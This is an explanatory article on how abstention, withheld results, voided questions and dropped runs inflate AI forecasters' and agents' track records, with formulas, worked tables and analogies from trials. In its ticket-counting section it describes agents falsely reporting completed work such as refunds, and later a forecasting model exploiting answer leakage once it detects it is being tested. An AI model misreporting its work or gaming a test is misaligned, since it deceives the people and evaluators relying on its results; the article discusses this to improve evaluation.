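# Selective abstention and survivorship bias in evaluating AI forecasters and agents

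## How failures drop out of a track record

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by only the members still in the record. A system practices selective abstention when it declines some tasks and answers the others. Both affect how people evaluate AI forecasters, which put probabilities on future events, and AI agents, which carry out jobs such as repairing a program. Outside evaluators usually have only a system's published results, so if bad results go missing more often than good ones, the system looks more reliable than it is.

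A task here means a piece of work that somebody can judge afterwards, such as a question to answer, an event to forecast, or a job for an agent. A task is eligible if a user offered it to the system or the system's maker claimed the system could handle it, whether or not a result appeared. Failures drop out of the record when the system abstains, when the reporting stops, or when the operator closes or withholds the product.

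### Abstention, halted reporting and closure

Abstention removes individual tasks from a track record. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" among the options. In the half of the test where the right answer was always listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. A ranking by accuracy on answered questions would compare Terra's results on every question with Astra's results on a little over a third of them. Astra's abstentions may well have been sensible, since it also had the best accuracy on the questions it answered. But a reader who sees only that accuracy can't tell how many questions Astra skipped, and Wilcox and colleagues advise reading accuracy and abstention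 rates together.

When a company stops reporting results, a whole period drops out of its track record. Tesla used to publish, every quarter, how many miles its cars drove between crashes with its driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. It stopped without explanation after the fourth quarter of 2022, as Electrek (2024) reported, and resumed in May 2024, when the newest quarter showed a marked improvement. The late figures also showed that the first quarter of 2023 was clearly worse than the same quarter a year earlier. Anyone who judged Autopilot from the published figures in early 2024 did so without that quarter. Electrek suspected that Tesla had stopped reporting because of it, which is plausible but unproven. The Star's *Tesla stopped reporting its Autopilot safety numbers online. Why?* (2022) described an earlier halt in 2021, and Electrek (2025) noted that when Tesla resumed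 reporting, it edited figures it had already released.

When an AI-run fund closes, the whole system drops out of the track record. In The Daily Upside's *AI-Powered ETFs Aren’t Living Up to Investor Expectations*, Bryan Armour of the research firm Morningstar counted twelve exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose their holdings. Morningstar began tracking the group around 2020, and seven of the funds have closed. Armour said the immediate cause was too little invested money, which he attributed to trading mistakes by the AI models. An investor who averages only the funds still on sale leaves out those seven. The loss of whole systems from a record is called attrition, and treating the remaining systems as the full set produces survivorship bias.

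### Coverage, selective risk and the Brier score

Two numbers describe a record with gaps. Coverage is the share of eligible tasks that have a result, and selective risk is the error rate on those tasks alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures for language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when an automatic classifier should refuse to classify, which weighed the harm of an error against the harm of a refusal. Neither number means much alone, because a system can usually lower its selective risk by answering fewer tasks. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

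Grading forecasts only as right or wrong ignores how confident they were. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, points out that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0025 and the forecast of 0.55 scores 0.2025. If it does not happen, they score 0.9025 and 0.3025. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

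A published Brier score averages over the questions the forecaster answered. It has the same weakness as selective risk, because skipped questions do not affect it.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

How much missing results distort a track record depends on why they are missing. If the machine that runs an agent's tests loses power and a day's results are lost, those results are probably much like the rest. Statisticians call such results missing completely at random.

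The confusingly named "missing at random" is a weaker condition than missing completely at random. It allows the chance of a gap to depend on something the record shows, such as the type of task, but not on the result within each type. If an operator published all of an agent's coding tasks and a randomly chosen half of its legal tasks, an evaluator could recover the right average by giving each published legal task double weight.

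Results are missing not at random when, even among similar tasks, the chance of seeing a result depends on how good or bad it is. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, gives the example of a bank that observes repayment only on the loans it granted. The data leave out some of what the loan officer knew about who was likely to default, so reweighting the granted loans cannot show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Howe says public tables of AI benchmark results have the same problem, because researchers who publish a method choose which standard datasets to report.

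A missing answer rarely shows whether it is missing at random. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and exceeded rate limits, as sources of completely random gaps, but it also uses questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of gaps that are not random. Either classification can be right, depending on whether the model would have got the refused questions wrong.

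An evaluator has to sort missing results by cause, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) does this for the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its analysis excludes the roughly 27% of runs that ended in a fault of the testing equipment, but keeps runs in which the agent ran out of time. The weakest agents mostly fail by running out of time, so excluding those runs would have inflated their scores in particular. Excluding equipment faults is safe only if the agents did not cause them, because an agent that crashes its own test environment has failed.

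Gaps in a track record can also make a forecaster look worse, even when no one is hiding anything. For example, a question about whether an event will happen by 2030 closes and enters the record as a yes if the event happens in 2026. Until the event happens or the deadline passes, the question stays open and is missing from the record. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster under these conditions and found that the forecasts looked systematically too low. Data from the forecasting platform Metaculus showed the same effect. Of 2,018 events with a known outcome, only 35 had a deadline still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

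### The overstatement identity

Missing results can inflate a system's recorded accuracy. Suppose a system had 1,000 eligible tasks, but its record covers only 700. It got 56 of those wrong, so its recorded accuracy is 92%. Suppose also that it failed half of the 300 missing tasks, or would have failed them had it answered. That adds 150 errors, for a total of 206. Accuracy over all 1,000 tasks is therefore 79.4%, which is 12.6 points lower than the published figure.

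In general, write c for coverage, r for the error rate on answered tasks and m for the error rate on missing ones. The answered tasks are a share c of the whole and the missing ones a share 1 − c, so

overall error = c·r + (1 − c)·m.

The record shows only r. Subtracting r from the overall error leaves

overstatement = (1 − c)(m − r).

With the numbers above, the bias is 0.30 × 0.42 = 0.126. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people who do not reply. Bose (2001), in *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics*, gives the bias as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The formula holds for any averaged loss, including the Brier score. If a forecaster scores 0.10 on the 70% of questions it answers and would have scored 0.25 on the rest, its score over all the questions would be 0.145.

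The overstatement is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. When m = r, the missing tasks went as well as the answered ones, and low coverage does not bias the estimate. For example, a record of 5% of tasks chosen at random is a small but unbiased sample. If m is below r, the record makes the system look worse than it is. The table keeps r at 8% and varies the other two variables.

| Coverage | m = 8% | m = 50% | m = 100% |
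|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 points | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 70% | 0 points | 12.6 points | 27.6 points |
| 30% | 0 points | 29.4 points | 64.4 points |

Survey research supports the warning against judging by coverage alone. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a comparison of two Pew polls, with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures. A Belgian health survey had a higher response rate, 61.4%, but its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than the one from a census that reached nearly everybody. Across 59 specialised studies, the response rate had very little correlation with the measured bias.

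This is little comfort when the gaps come from abstention. People fail to answer surveys for many reasons, many of them unrelated to the question, but a system that abstains well declines the questions it is likely to get wrong, so m is above r by design. Zhang and colleagues measured m directly by having three small open models answer every question, then withholding the answers that a confidence measure scored lowest. Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong with a crude confidence measure, and 85% with a better one. The exact figures are specific to those models and questions, but the direction should be general. At a given coverage, the better a system chooses what to decline, the more its published accuracy exceeds its accuracy on all the questions, so a large overstatement does not prove bad conduct.

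Halted reporting and closed products have no such innocent explanation by default, and in those cases people outside the company usually don't know m. When coverage is low, it is sensible to at least ask about the missing results. NCES's *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* standard requires the US education statisticians to assess the possible bias before they release any data with a response rate below 85%. At 70%, the system in the worked example would fall under that rule.

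### Two questions a record can answer

The 92% figure correctly measures how good the delivered answers are, but it misleads readers who take it as the share of the workload that the system does well.

Zhang and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how accuracy on answered questions can differ from accuracy on all questions. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes one error per hundred answers, against ten for the second, but it is nearly useless for the whole workload because it correctly answers only 4.95% of the questions, against 72%. Real models show milder versions of this. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, declined 13% of questions and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted, or 55.7% of the total. The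 benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes both accuracy over all questions, including unanswered ones, and a separate hallucination rate for its AA-Omniscience test.

The quality of the answers a system gives is the right measure for someone deciding whether to act on one of them. A doctor with a model's diagnosis needs to know how often such diagnoses are wrong, and the cases the model skipped don't matter. The share of the workload done well is the right measure for deciding whether to buy the system, how many staff to keep, or whether agents can now do a certain kind of job. It is also nearly always needed for comparing systems with different coverage.

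The answer to the workload question depends on what happened to the missing tasks, because that determines m. If the system did them and the operator withheld the results, m is the error rate in those results, and 79.4% of the work in the example is done well. If the system declined them and nobody else did them, they all count as undone, so m is 100% and the share done well falls to 64.4%. If the system declined them and passed them to a person who errs on 5% of them, the system and the person together make 71 errors in 1,000 tasks, and 92.9% of the work is done well. An error rate of 5% is probably too low, because the declined tasks tend to be the hard ones, but even at 20% the total is 116 errors, compared with 206 if the system had answered everything itself.

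*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, observes that in many applications no prediction is better than a wrong one, and that a withheld prediction can go to an expert as a lower-confidence candidate. Abstention helps only if users can see that the system abstained and have somewhere else to turn. A chemist who sees an unlabelled spectrum can ask a colleague. But someone who leaves an agent to file forty forms overnight, and finds thirty confirmations in the morning with no mention of the other ten, can't seek help with those until they count the forms. A person's time also costs money, so a buyer who credits the system with the 92.9% should also count the cost of human work on 300 tasks.

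## Counting every eligible task, including those an agent abandons

The overstatement formula needs the number of missing tasks, which published records often omit. An evaluator then has to reconstruct the denominator of the success rate, which is the total number of eligible tasks. The evaluator should list tasks from the place they arrive, such as a ticket queue, a benchmark's task file or the set of questions put to a forecaster, because a log of finished work may leave out abandoned tasks. The evaluator should finalize the list before seeing any results, and then give every task on it exactly one outcome.

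Most tasks have one of nine outcomes. A task is answered if it has a result that can be graded, right or wrong. It is refused if the agent declined it, timed out if the agent was still working at the time limit, and crashed if the agent stopped with an error. Sometimes a person takes the task over, or software reroutes it to another model. A task is void if nobody can fairly judge it, for example because a ticket duplicates an earlier one, unresolved if nobody knows the right answer yet, and unpublished if the operator has withheld the result. Refusals count as abstentions, as do hand-offs if the agent chose them, but timeouts and crashes do not, because the agent tried the task.

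Some tasks fit two labels, so the evaluator also needs a fixed order of precedence. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, attributes a failed check first to the test equipment, if there was a grading fault or a long outage at the model provider, then to the builder that configured the agent, and only then to the agent. Checks that failed through equipment faults are regraded and don't count, but a crash halfway through a ticket can count against the agent. Whatever the order, the nine counts must add up to the length of the original list, or some tasks are still missing.

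### Three success rates from 1,000 tickets

Suppose a company gives a support agent 1,000 tickets in a month. The table sorts the tickets into groups and shows how each group counts in three success rates. Accuracy on answered tickets is the number the agent got right divided by the number it answered. Containment, a common measure in customer service, is the share of tickets that never reached a human. The share of the workload done well is the number the agent got right divided by all 1,000.

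| Outcome | Tickets | Accuracy on answered tickets | Containment | Share of workload done well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 560 | success | success | success |
| Answered wrongly | 80 | failure | success | failure |
| Refused | 40 | left out | success | failure |
| Timed out | 50 | left out | success | failure |
| Crashed | 30 | left out | success | failure |
| Handed to a human | 120 | left out | failure | failure |
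| Rerouted to another model | 40 | left out | success | no credit |
| Void | 20 | left out | success | no credit |
| Unresolved | 30 | left out | success | no credit |
| Unpublished | 30 | left out | success | no credit |
| Rate | 1,000 | 560/640 = 87.5% | 880/1,000 = 88.0% | 560/1,000 = 56.0% |

Accuracy on answered tickets and containment are both near 88%, but only by coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other. Containment counts 320 tickets as successes even though the agent did not answer them correctly, including the 80 it got wrong and the 30 on which it crashed.

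The 56.0% is a cautious figure, because the void, unresolved and unpublished tickets get no credit. If all 80 had gone well, the figure would be 64.0%. The evaluator could also remove the 20 void tickets from the denominator, which gives 57.1%, but only if a rule written beforehand made them void. Successes on rerouted tickets count toward the company's results, not this agent's. If the other model solved 30 of its 40 tickets and the staff solved 100 of their 120, the company served 690 of its 1,000 customers well.

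Vendors of support agents also quote a "resolution rate", which has no standard meaning. A vendor might count a ticket as resolved when the customer confirms it, when the agent closes it, or when the customer doesn't write back. Under the last definition, a customer who gives up counts as a success. A buyer therefore needs the vendor's written definition to interpret the rate. Even then, the definition is evidence only of what the vendor counts, not of whether customers got help.

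All three rates also depend on correct labels. In a silent hand-off, a person finishes the job but it is logged as the agent's work. In a false report of completion, the agent claims to have done something it hasn't, such as issuing a refund, and nobody checks. If 50 of the 560 "correct" tickets were silent hand-offs and another 60 were false reports, the agent resolved only 450 correctly.

| Correction | Accuracy on answered tickets | Containment | Share of workload done well |
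|---|---|---|---|
| None (as logged) | 87.5% | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Silent hand-offs only | 86.4% | 83.0% | 51.0% |
| False reports only | 78.1% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 76.3% | 83.0% | 45.0% |

Containment doesn't change when the false reports are discovered, because no human touched those tickets. Accuracy on answered tickets hardly changes when silent hand-offs are discovered, because those tickets are removed from both its numerator and its denominator. Only the share of the workload done well falls by the full amount in both cases. An evaluator can find silent hand-offs by comparing the agent's log with the support staff's records, but finding false reports requires checking whether the refund actually left the account. *Context2Agent Bench* includes checks of this kind, which test whether a ticket ended in the correct state.

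### Two rules from medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with missing cases, and two of their rules also work well for evaluating agents. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to groups at random, but some patients never receive their treatment and others drop out. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers still analyse every patient as part of their assigned group.

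*Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* explains the principle with an imaginary trial in which 100 patients are assigned to heart surgery and drugs, and another 100 to drugs alone. The surgery takes place six weeks after assignment and has no effect on survival. In each group, 15 patients die within three weeks and 15 more die later, so mortality is 30% in both. A researcher who counted only the surgery patients who lived long enough to have the operation would find 15 deaths among 85, or 17.6%, and the surgery would seem to have cut mortality by about two-fifths. An evaluator makes the same mistake by counting only the agent runs that lasted long enough to produce an answer.

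Researchers still drop enrolled patients from trials. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* lists the usual reasons: the data are incomplete, the patient never got the treatment, or the patient turned out to be ineligible. The equivalents for agents are a damaged log, a run that never started and a ticket judged out of scope.

Late exclusions changed the result of a well-known trial in the 1970s. The Anturane Reinfarction Trial tested whether the drug sulfinpyrazone (Anturane) could prevent deaths among more than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack. *Data Quality* (Temple, 2018), a talk by a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who had reviewed the trial, gives the numbers. The trial reported 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on the drug, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). But the analysis left out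 nine patients who were excluded after they died, for being ineligible or for not taking their pills. Eight of them were in the drug group. With all nine restored, the deaths were 63 and 51, a difference that chance could easily produce (p > 0.2). The FDA did not approve the drug for this use.

The trial also left out patients who died in their first week on the drug or more than a week after stopping it, on the grounds that the drug could not have been working then. Those exclusions fell fairly evenly on the two groups and made little difference. Temple objects more to the other nine, because they were chosen after the deaths and nobody could show that the people choosing them didn't know who had taken the drug.

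The trial's cause-of-death labels were unreliable too. Its most striking claim was that 24 patients on placebo died suddenly in the first six months, against 6 on the drug. Temple re-reviewed about half of all the deaths, and that alone changed the count to 18 against 11. Temple knew which patients had taken the drug, so the revised count could also be biased. An operator who sorts failed runs into "agent error" and "infrastructure error" after seeing the scores can bias the result in the same way.

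Diagnostic tests come closer to abstention, because a scan can be unreadable. Studies usually report a test's sensitivity, which is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy people it clears. Both come from a table with two rows, for positive and negative results, and two columns, for ill and healthy people. A 3×2 table adds a row for unreadable results. Here is an invented one:

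| Scan result | Patients with disease | Patients without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 |
| Negative | 2 | 80 |
| Unreadable | 8 | 10 |

Without the unreadable scans, sensitivity is 90/92, or 97.8%, and specificity is 80/90, or 88.9%. The intention-to-diagnose rule counts every unreadable scan as an error: a false negative if the patient is ill and a false positive if the patient is healthy. This lowers sensitivity to 90% and specificity to 80%.

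Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, applied the rule to CT scans of the heart's arteries. They could calculate results with and without unreadable scans for 26 of 120 eligible studies, covering 2,298 patients. Including the unreadable scans lowered pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive scan multiplies the odds of disease, from 9.1 to 4.4. The effect can be larger in patients who are harder to scan. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, which studied candidates for a heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable, and including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66%.

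Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that the rule is too harsh. Dropping unreadable scans gives the correct sensitivity and specificity if, among patients with the same true condition, those scans would have been right as often as readable ones. Ma and colleagues simulated a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, with one result in ten missing in this way. Intention-to-diagnose put both figures about 12% below their true values. When they reanalysed the 26 heart studies with their own method, they estimated sensitivity at 98.0%, almost the same as with the unreadable scans left out.

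Their assumption is doubtful for heart scans. Calcium deposits in the arteries often make images unreadable, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes, and calcified arteries are probably also harder to judge correctly. The two sides are also answering different questions. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurately the scan detects disease when it gives a reading, while Schuetz and colleagues estimate how often a patient who goes for a scan gets the right diagnosis. An agent's buyer is in the patient's position, so intention-to-diagnose is the better default for agents. If the operator also publishes the third row, readers can calculate both figures.

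### How agent benchmarks score crashes, timeouts and refusals

The agent benchmarks of 2026 generally count a crash or timeout caused by the agent as a failure. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives these episodes zero and does not rerun them. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is slightly more lenient, because it tests whatever the agent had produced when time ran out. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that 11.8% of the timed-out runs pass. Counting them as passes seems right, since an agent may have finished the task and still been checking its work.

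A results table should still list timeouts in their own row, because their number depends on the time limit. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools) than with another, but most of that gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. The model could therefore have completed many of the tasks it failed with the slower harness if it had been given more time. A buyer with a deadline may rightly count these as failures, but only if the benchmark's time limit is close to the buyer's own.

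The benchmarks differ in how they handle runs affected by faults in the test equipment. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes them. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts every run without a score as zero, whatever the cause. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) replaces interrupted runs until every slot has a result, and uses completion time and status, never score, to choose which runs count.

Whether to count runs without a score hardly matters when nearly every run has one. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs had scores, so the other 11 could change a success rate by about half a percentage point at most. The choice matters much more in *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 200 command-line tasks. The test software suited an agent called Terminus-2 but sometimes failed before other agents could begin, for instance because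 of conflicts between software packages. The paper reports each score with and without these failed starts. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, Terminus-2 solved 62.5% of all tasks and the OpenHands agent solved 45.0%. Excluding failed starts raises these figures to 64.8% and 57.3%, which reduces Terminus-2's lead from 17.5 percentage points to 7.5.

The scores without failed starts give a fairer comparison of the two agents' abilities. But a company that planned to run OpenHands on the same software would want the 45.0% score, because it counts tasks that never start as not done.

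Replacing crashed runs with new attempts can inflate a score as much as dropping them. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts, answers wrongly on a quarter and crashes on a quarter. If the evaluator reruns each crashed attempt until the agent gives an answer, the recorded success rate is 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%, the same as if the evaluator had deleted the crashes. *Handling Errors*, from the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, warns that tasks which trigger a bug in the agent may get extra chances this way. It advises checking whether retried tasks have different results from the rest. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain servers and networks, prevents this by allowing retries only for faults that occur before the agent starts work. If the agent then damages its environment so badly that the grading program can't run, the attempt scores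 zero and stays in the denominator.

Software settings can determine whether refusals count in the denominator. By default, Inspect scores a refused task on whatever the agent produced. The score is typically zero, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* points out that this looks the same as a real failure. To make refusals visible, an evaluator can have Inspect record them as errors. But Inspect doesn't score errored tasks by default, so if the evaluator also lets the run continue past errors, the refusals drop out of the average. An agent that solved 60 of 100 tasks and refused 20 would then score 75% instead of 60%.

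An example in the same manual, from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, shows how a correct calculation can mislead. Of four tasks, one has a right answer and one has a wrong answer. On the third, the scoring program fails, and on the fourth, the grading model gives no usable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, although only one task in four is a confirmed success. Inspect's log records what happened to the last two tasks, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell that they went unscored.

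Rerouting a declined request to another model can hide the refusal altogether. Claude 5 models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and an evaluator can have another Claude model respond instead. In the manual's example, Claude Opus 4.8 handles requests that Claude Fable 5 declines. The Inspect framework records which model produced each response. Without that record, a score reported for Fable could include responses from Opus and overstate Fable's coverage.

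### Void and unresolved forecasts

A forecasting question becomes void when its judge decides that the wording doesn't settle the answer, and the forecast then gets no score. World Monitor, a service that publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and economics, keeps a public ledger that shows how many of its questions were void. In July, *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, by its founder Habib (2026), reported that 92 of 124 closed questions were void, which left 32 with a score.

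An audit in October found the ledger's figures unreliable. World Monitor had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some on a later probability than the one it first published. The ledger therefore can't show how well the system forecasts, but it does show how voids can skew an average. In the July figures, 76 of the voids concerned infrastructure, the subject with the worst score. Infrastructure made up 70% of the closed questions but only about a third of the scored ones, so most of the overall score came from subjects where the system seemed to do better.

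Habib attributes the voids to vague criteria, which is plausible, and the count was at least published in the ledger. But an operator that judges its own forecasts, as World Monitor did, could void its worst misses. It should write the rules for voiding in advance and have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts apply them. Temple demands much the same of people who remove patients from a trial.

Unresolved questions distort a forecaster's record even when everybody is honest, and Lehmann treats this distortion as a form of survivorship bias. Lehmann simulated a perfect forecaster and graded its forecasts of 100,000 events at ten successive dates. The forecasts matched the outcomes only at the last date, when all the deadlines had passed.

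The remedy is to select questions by their deadlines rather than by whether the answer is known. An evaluator grading a record in December 2026 should exclude a question about whether an event will happen by 2030, even if it already has, because similar questions about events that haven't happened are still open. Metaculus already makes this adjustment in its public track record, according to Lehmann. Long deadlines can delay grading for decades. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and under this rule nobody can grade them until 2038. If it had given a probability for each year, evaluators could grade the years that have passed.

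*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that selecting questions by whether they have resolved can also make a language model look more skilled than it is. Researchers often test models on past questions with known answers, because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months. But the fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer. One published dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because without a war the question would still have been open.

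At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another. A model can exploit it only if it can detect that it is being tested on past events. A model that used the flaw to answer 10% of the questions correctly with certainty, and assigned 50% to the rest, would have a Brier score of 0.225 instead of 0.25 without any forecasting skill.

Paleka and colleagues would keep a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed its answer by the test date, whichever answer proved correct. For questions with deadlines, this is equivalent to Lehmann's remedy. The rule doesn't help with questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports. For example, reporters write less about a company after it shuts down, so the set is unlikely to include a question about its revenue two quarters later. A forecaster could reasonably have been asked that question before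 the closure, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Signs of a shrunken denominator

Most readers never see the task list, so they have to look for signs of missing tasks in the published figures, where a single percentage is sometimes enough. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, every task is worth half a percentage point, so the higher OpenHands score of 57.3% can't be out of 200. It is 90 successes out of 157 tasks. Chu and colleagues disclose that they removed the failed starts, but the same arithmetic can also detect removals that aren't disclosed. It works best when the number of tasks is small.

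Totals that disagree within one document are another sign that cases are missing. *Matters arising*, a letter about a small trial of treatment for blood clots in the lung, points out that a group of 14 patients had shrunk to 13 in the trial's diagram and to 12 in its text. Phrases such as "of completed runs" or "of resolved tickets" are also worth checking, because the system's own behavior partly determines which tasks are counted. When systems are compared, each should have a similar number of excluded tasks. The Anturane trial had few late exclusions, but they were split eight to one between its two groups.

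A long record of agent runs with no timeouts is suspicious unless the time limit was very generous. Replaced runs are harder to detect because they don't show up in the percentage, so readers need to know how many runs were made for each score. *Accelerate Bench* reports that its main comparison had 768 scored runs and another 414 that didn't count. Most of the 414 stopped because of faults in the equipment or the model provider's service, and 65 were eligible runs replaced by newer ones.

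## Measuring error at each level of coverage

An evaluator with a full list of eligible tasks can also work out how a system's error rate would change if it answered fewer of them. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer and withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. The operator can move the threshold, so a published error rate applies to only one setting, while a risk–coverage curve shows the error rate at every setting.

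To draw the curve, the evaluator has the system answer every task, grades the answers and sorts them by confidence, highest first. The evaluator then works out what would have happened if the system had given only its most confident answer, only its top two, and so on down the list. Write N for the number of tasks, and let eᵢ be 1 if the i-th most confident answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the system gives only its top k answers,

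coverage = k/N

selective risk: Rₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k.

Each value of k gives one point. If only the third of five answers is wrong, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The last point, at full coverage, is always the ordinary error rate.

Two reference lines help in reading a curve. If the confidence scores carry no information about which answers are right, the order is random and the expected curve is flat at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses this line as its baseline. The second line is the best possible curve, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives for a model with overall accuracy a. A perfect ordering puts every right answer first, so accuracy is 100% until coverage reaches a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. A model that is right 80% of the time could make no errors at 80%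 coverage, and at 90% coverage at most 88.9% of its answers could be right.

Real curves fall short of the best line partly because confidence scores rank some wrong answers above right ones. The usual way to recalibrate a model is to rescale its scores so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot found that this does little to close the gap. Rescaling rarely changes the order of the answers, so good calibration is weak evidence that a system will decline the right tasks.

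The same curve works for probability forecasts, with the Brier score in place of the error rate and distance from 50% as the measure of confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster says 90% on half its questions and 50% on the other half. Its expected Brier score is 0.17 over all the questions, but 0.09 if it publishes only the 90% forecasts, even though the forecasts themselves are no better.

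### The area under the curve and its flaw

Researchers who compare many systems usually reduce each curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). On a finite test it is the mean of the selective risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N.

A smaller area under the risk-coverage curve is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes this area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random.

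In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. The table shows five answers, one of them wrong, with the error at successively lower positions in the ranking. It compares the AURC with the alternative they propose, which averages generalized risk. Generalized risk is the number of tasks answered wrongly divided by the number of all eligible tasks, so the denominator stays at five.

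| Rank of the one error | Selective risk at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% coverage | Mean selective risk (AURC) | Mean generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 4th | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 5th (least confident) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 | 0.040 | 0.04 |

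The system is 80% accurate in every row. Moving the error from fifth place to fourth raises the AURC by 0.05, but moving it from second to first raises it by 0.20, because an error in first place makes the selective risk 100% at the first coverage level and 50% at the second. Mean generalized risk rises by 0.04 each time the error moves up one place.

The imbalance persists in large tests. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues prove in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2025) that the AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error that outranks 99% of the answers has a weight of 4.61, 6.6 times the weight of 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking.

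Users are least likely to catch confident errors, which may justify a heavy penalty, but AURC's penalty can outweigh everything else. Suppose systems A and B each give ten answers. A gets its most and least confident answers wrong, while B gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong. B is less accurate, at 70% against 80%. It also orders its answers worse. If an evaluator picks one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 43% of the time for B and 50% for A. Yet B has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.259 against 0.303. Traub and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of reversal with twenty answers.

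### Generalized risk and the AUGRC

Generalized risk equals coverage multiplied by selective risk. It never falls as coverage grows, because another answer can add an error but can't reduce the contribution of earlier errors. The area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, called the AUGRC, is 0.11 for system A and 0.18 for system B, so it ranks A, the better system, first.

Traub and colleagues also derive a formula for the AUGRC from two familiar quantities:

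AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

Here a is accuracy at full coverage, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first term is the error added by ordering the answers badly, and the second is what remains when the ordering is perfect. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers the AUGRC but doesn't always lower the AURC.

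If somebody draws two of a system's answers at random, the AUGRC is half the chance that the more confident one is wrong. The formula assumes a very large number of answers, so for the five-answer table it gives 0.18 and 0.02 at the two extremes instead of 0.20 and 0.04. The difference is (1 − a)/2N, which is negligible in a test of a thousand tasks.

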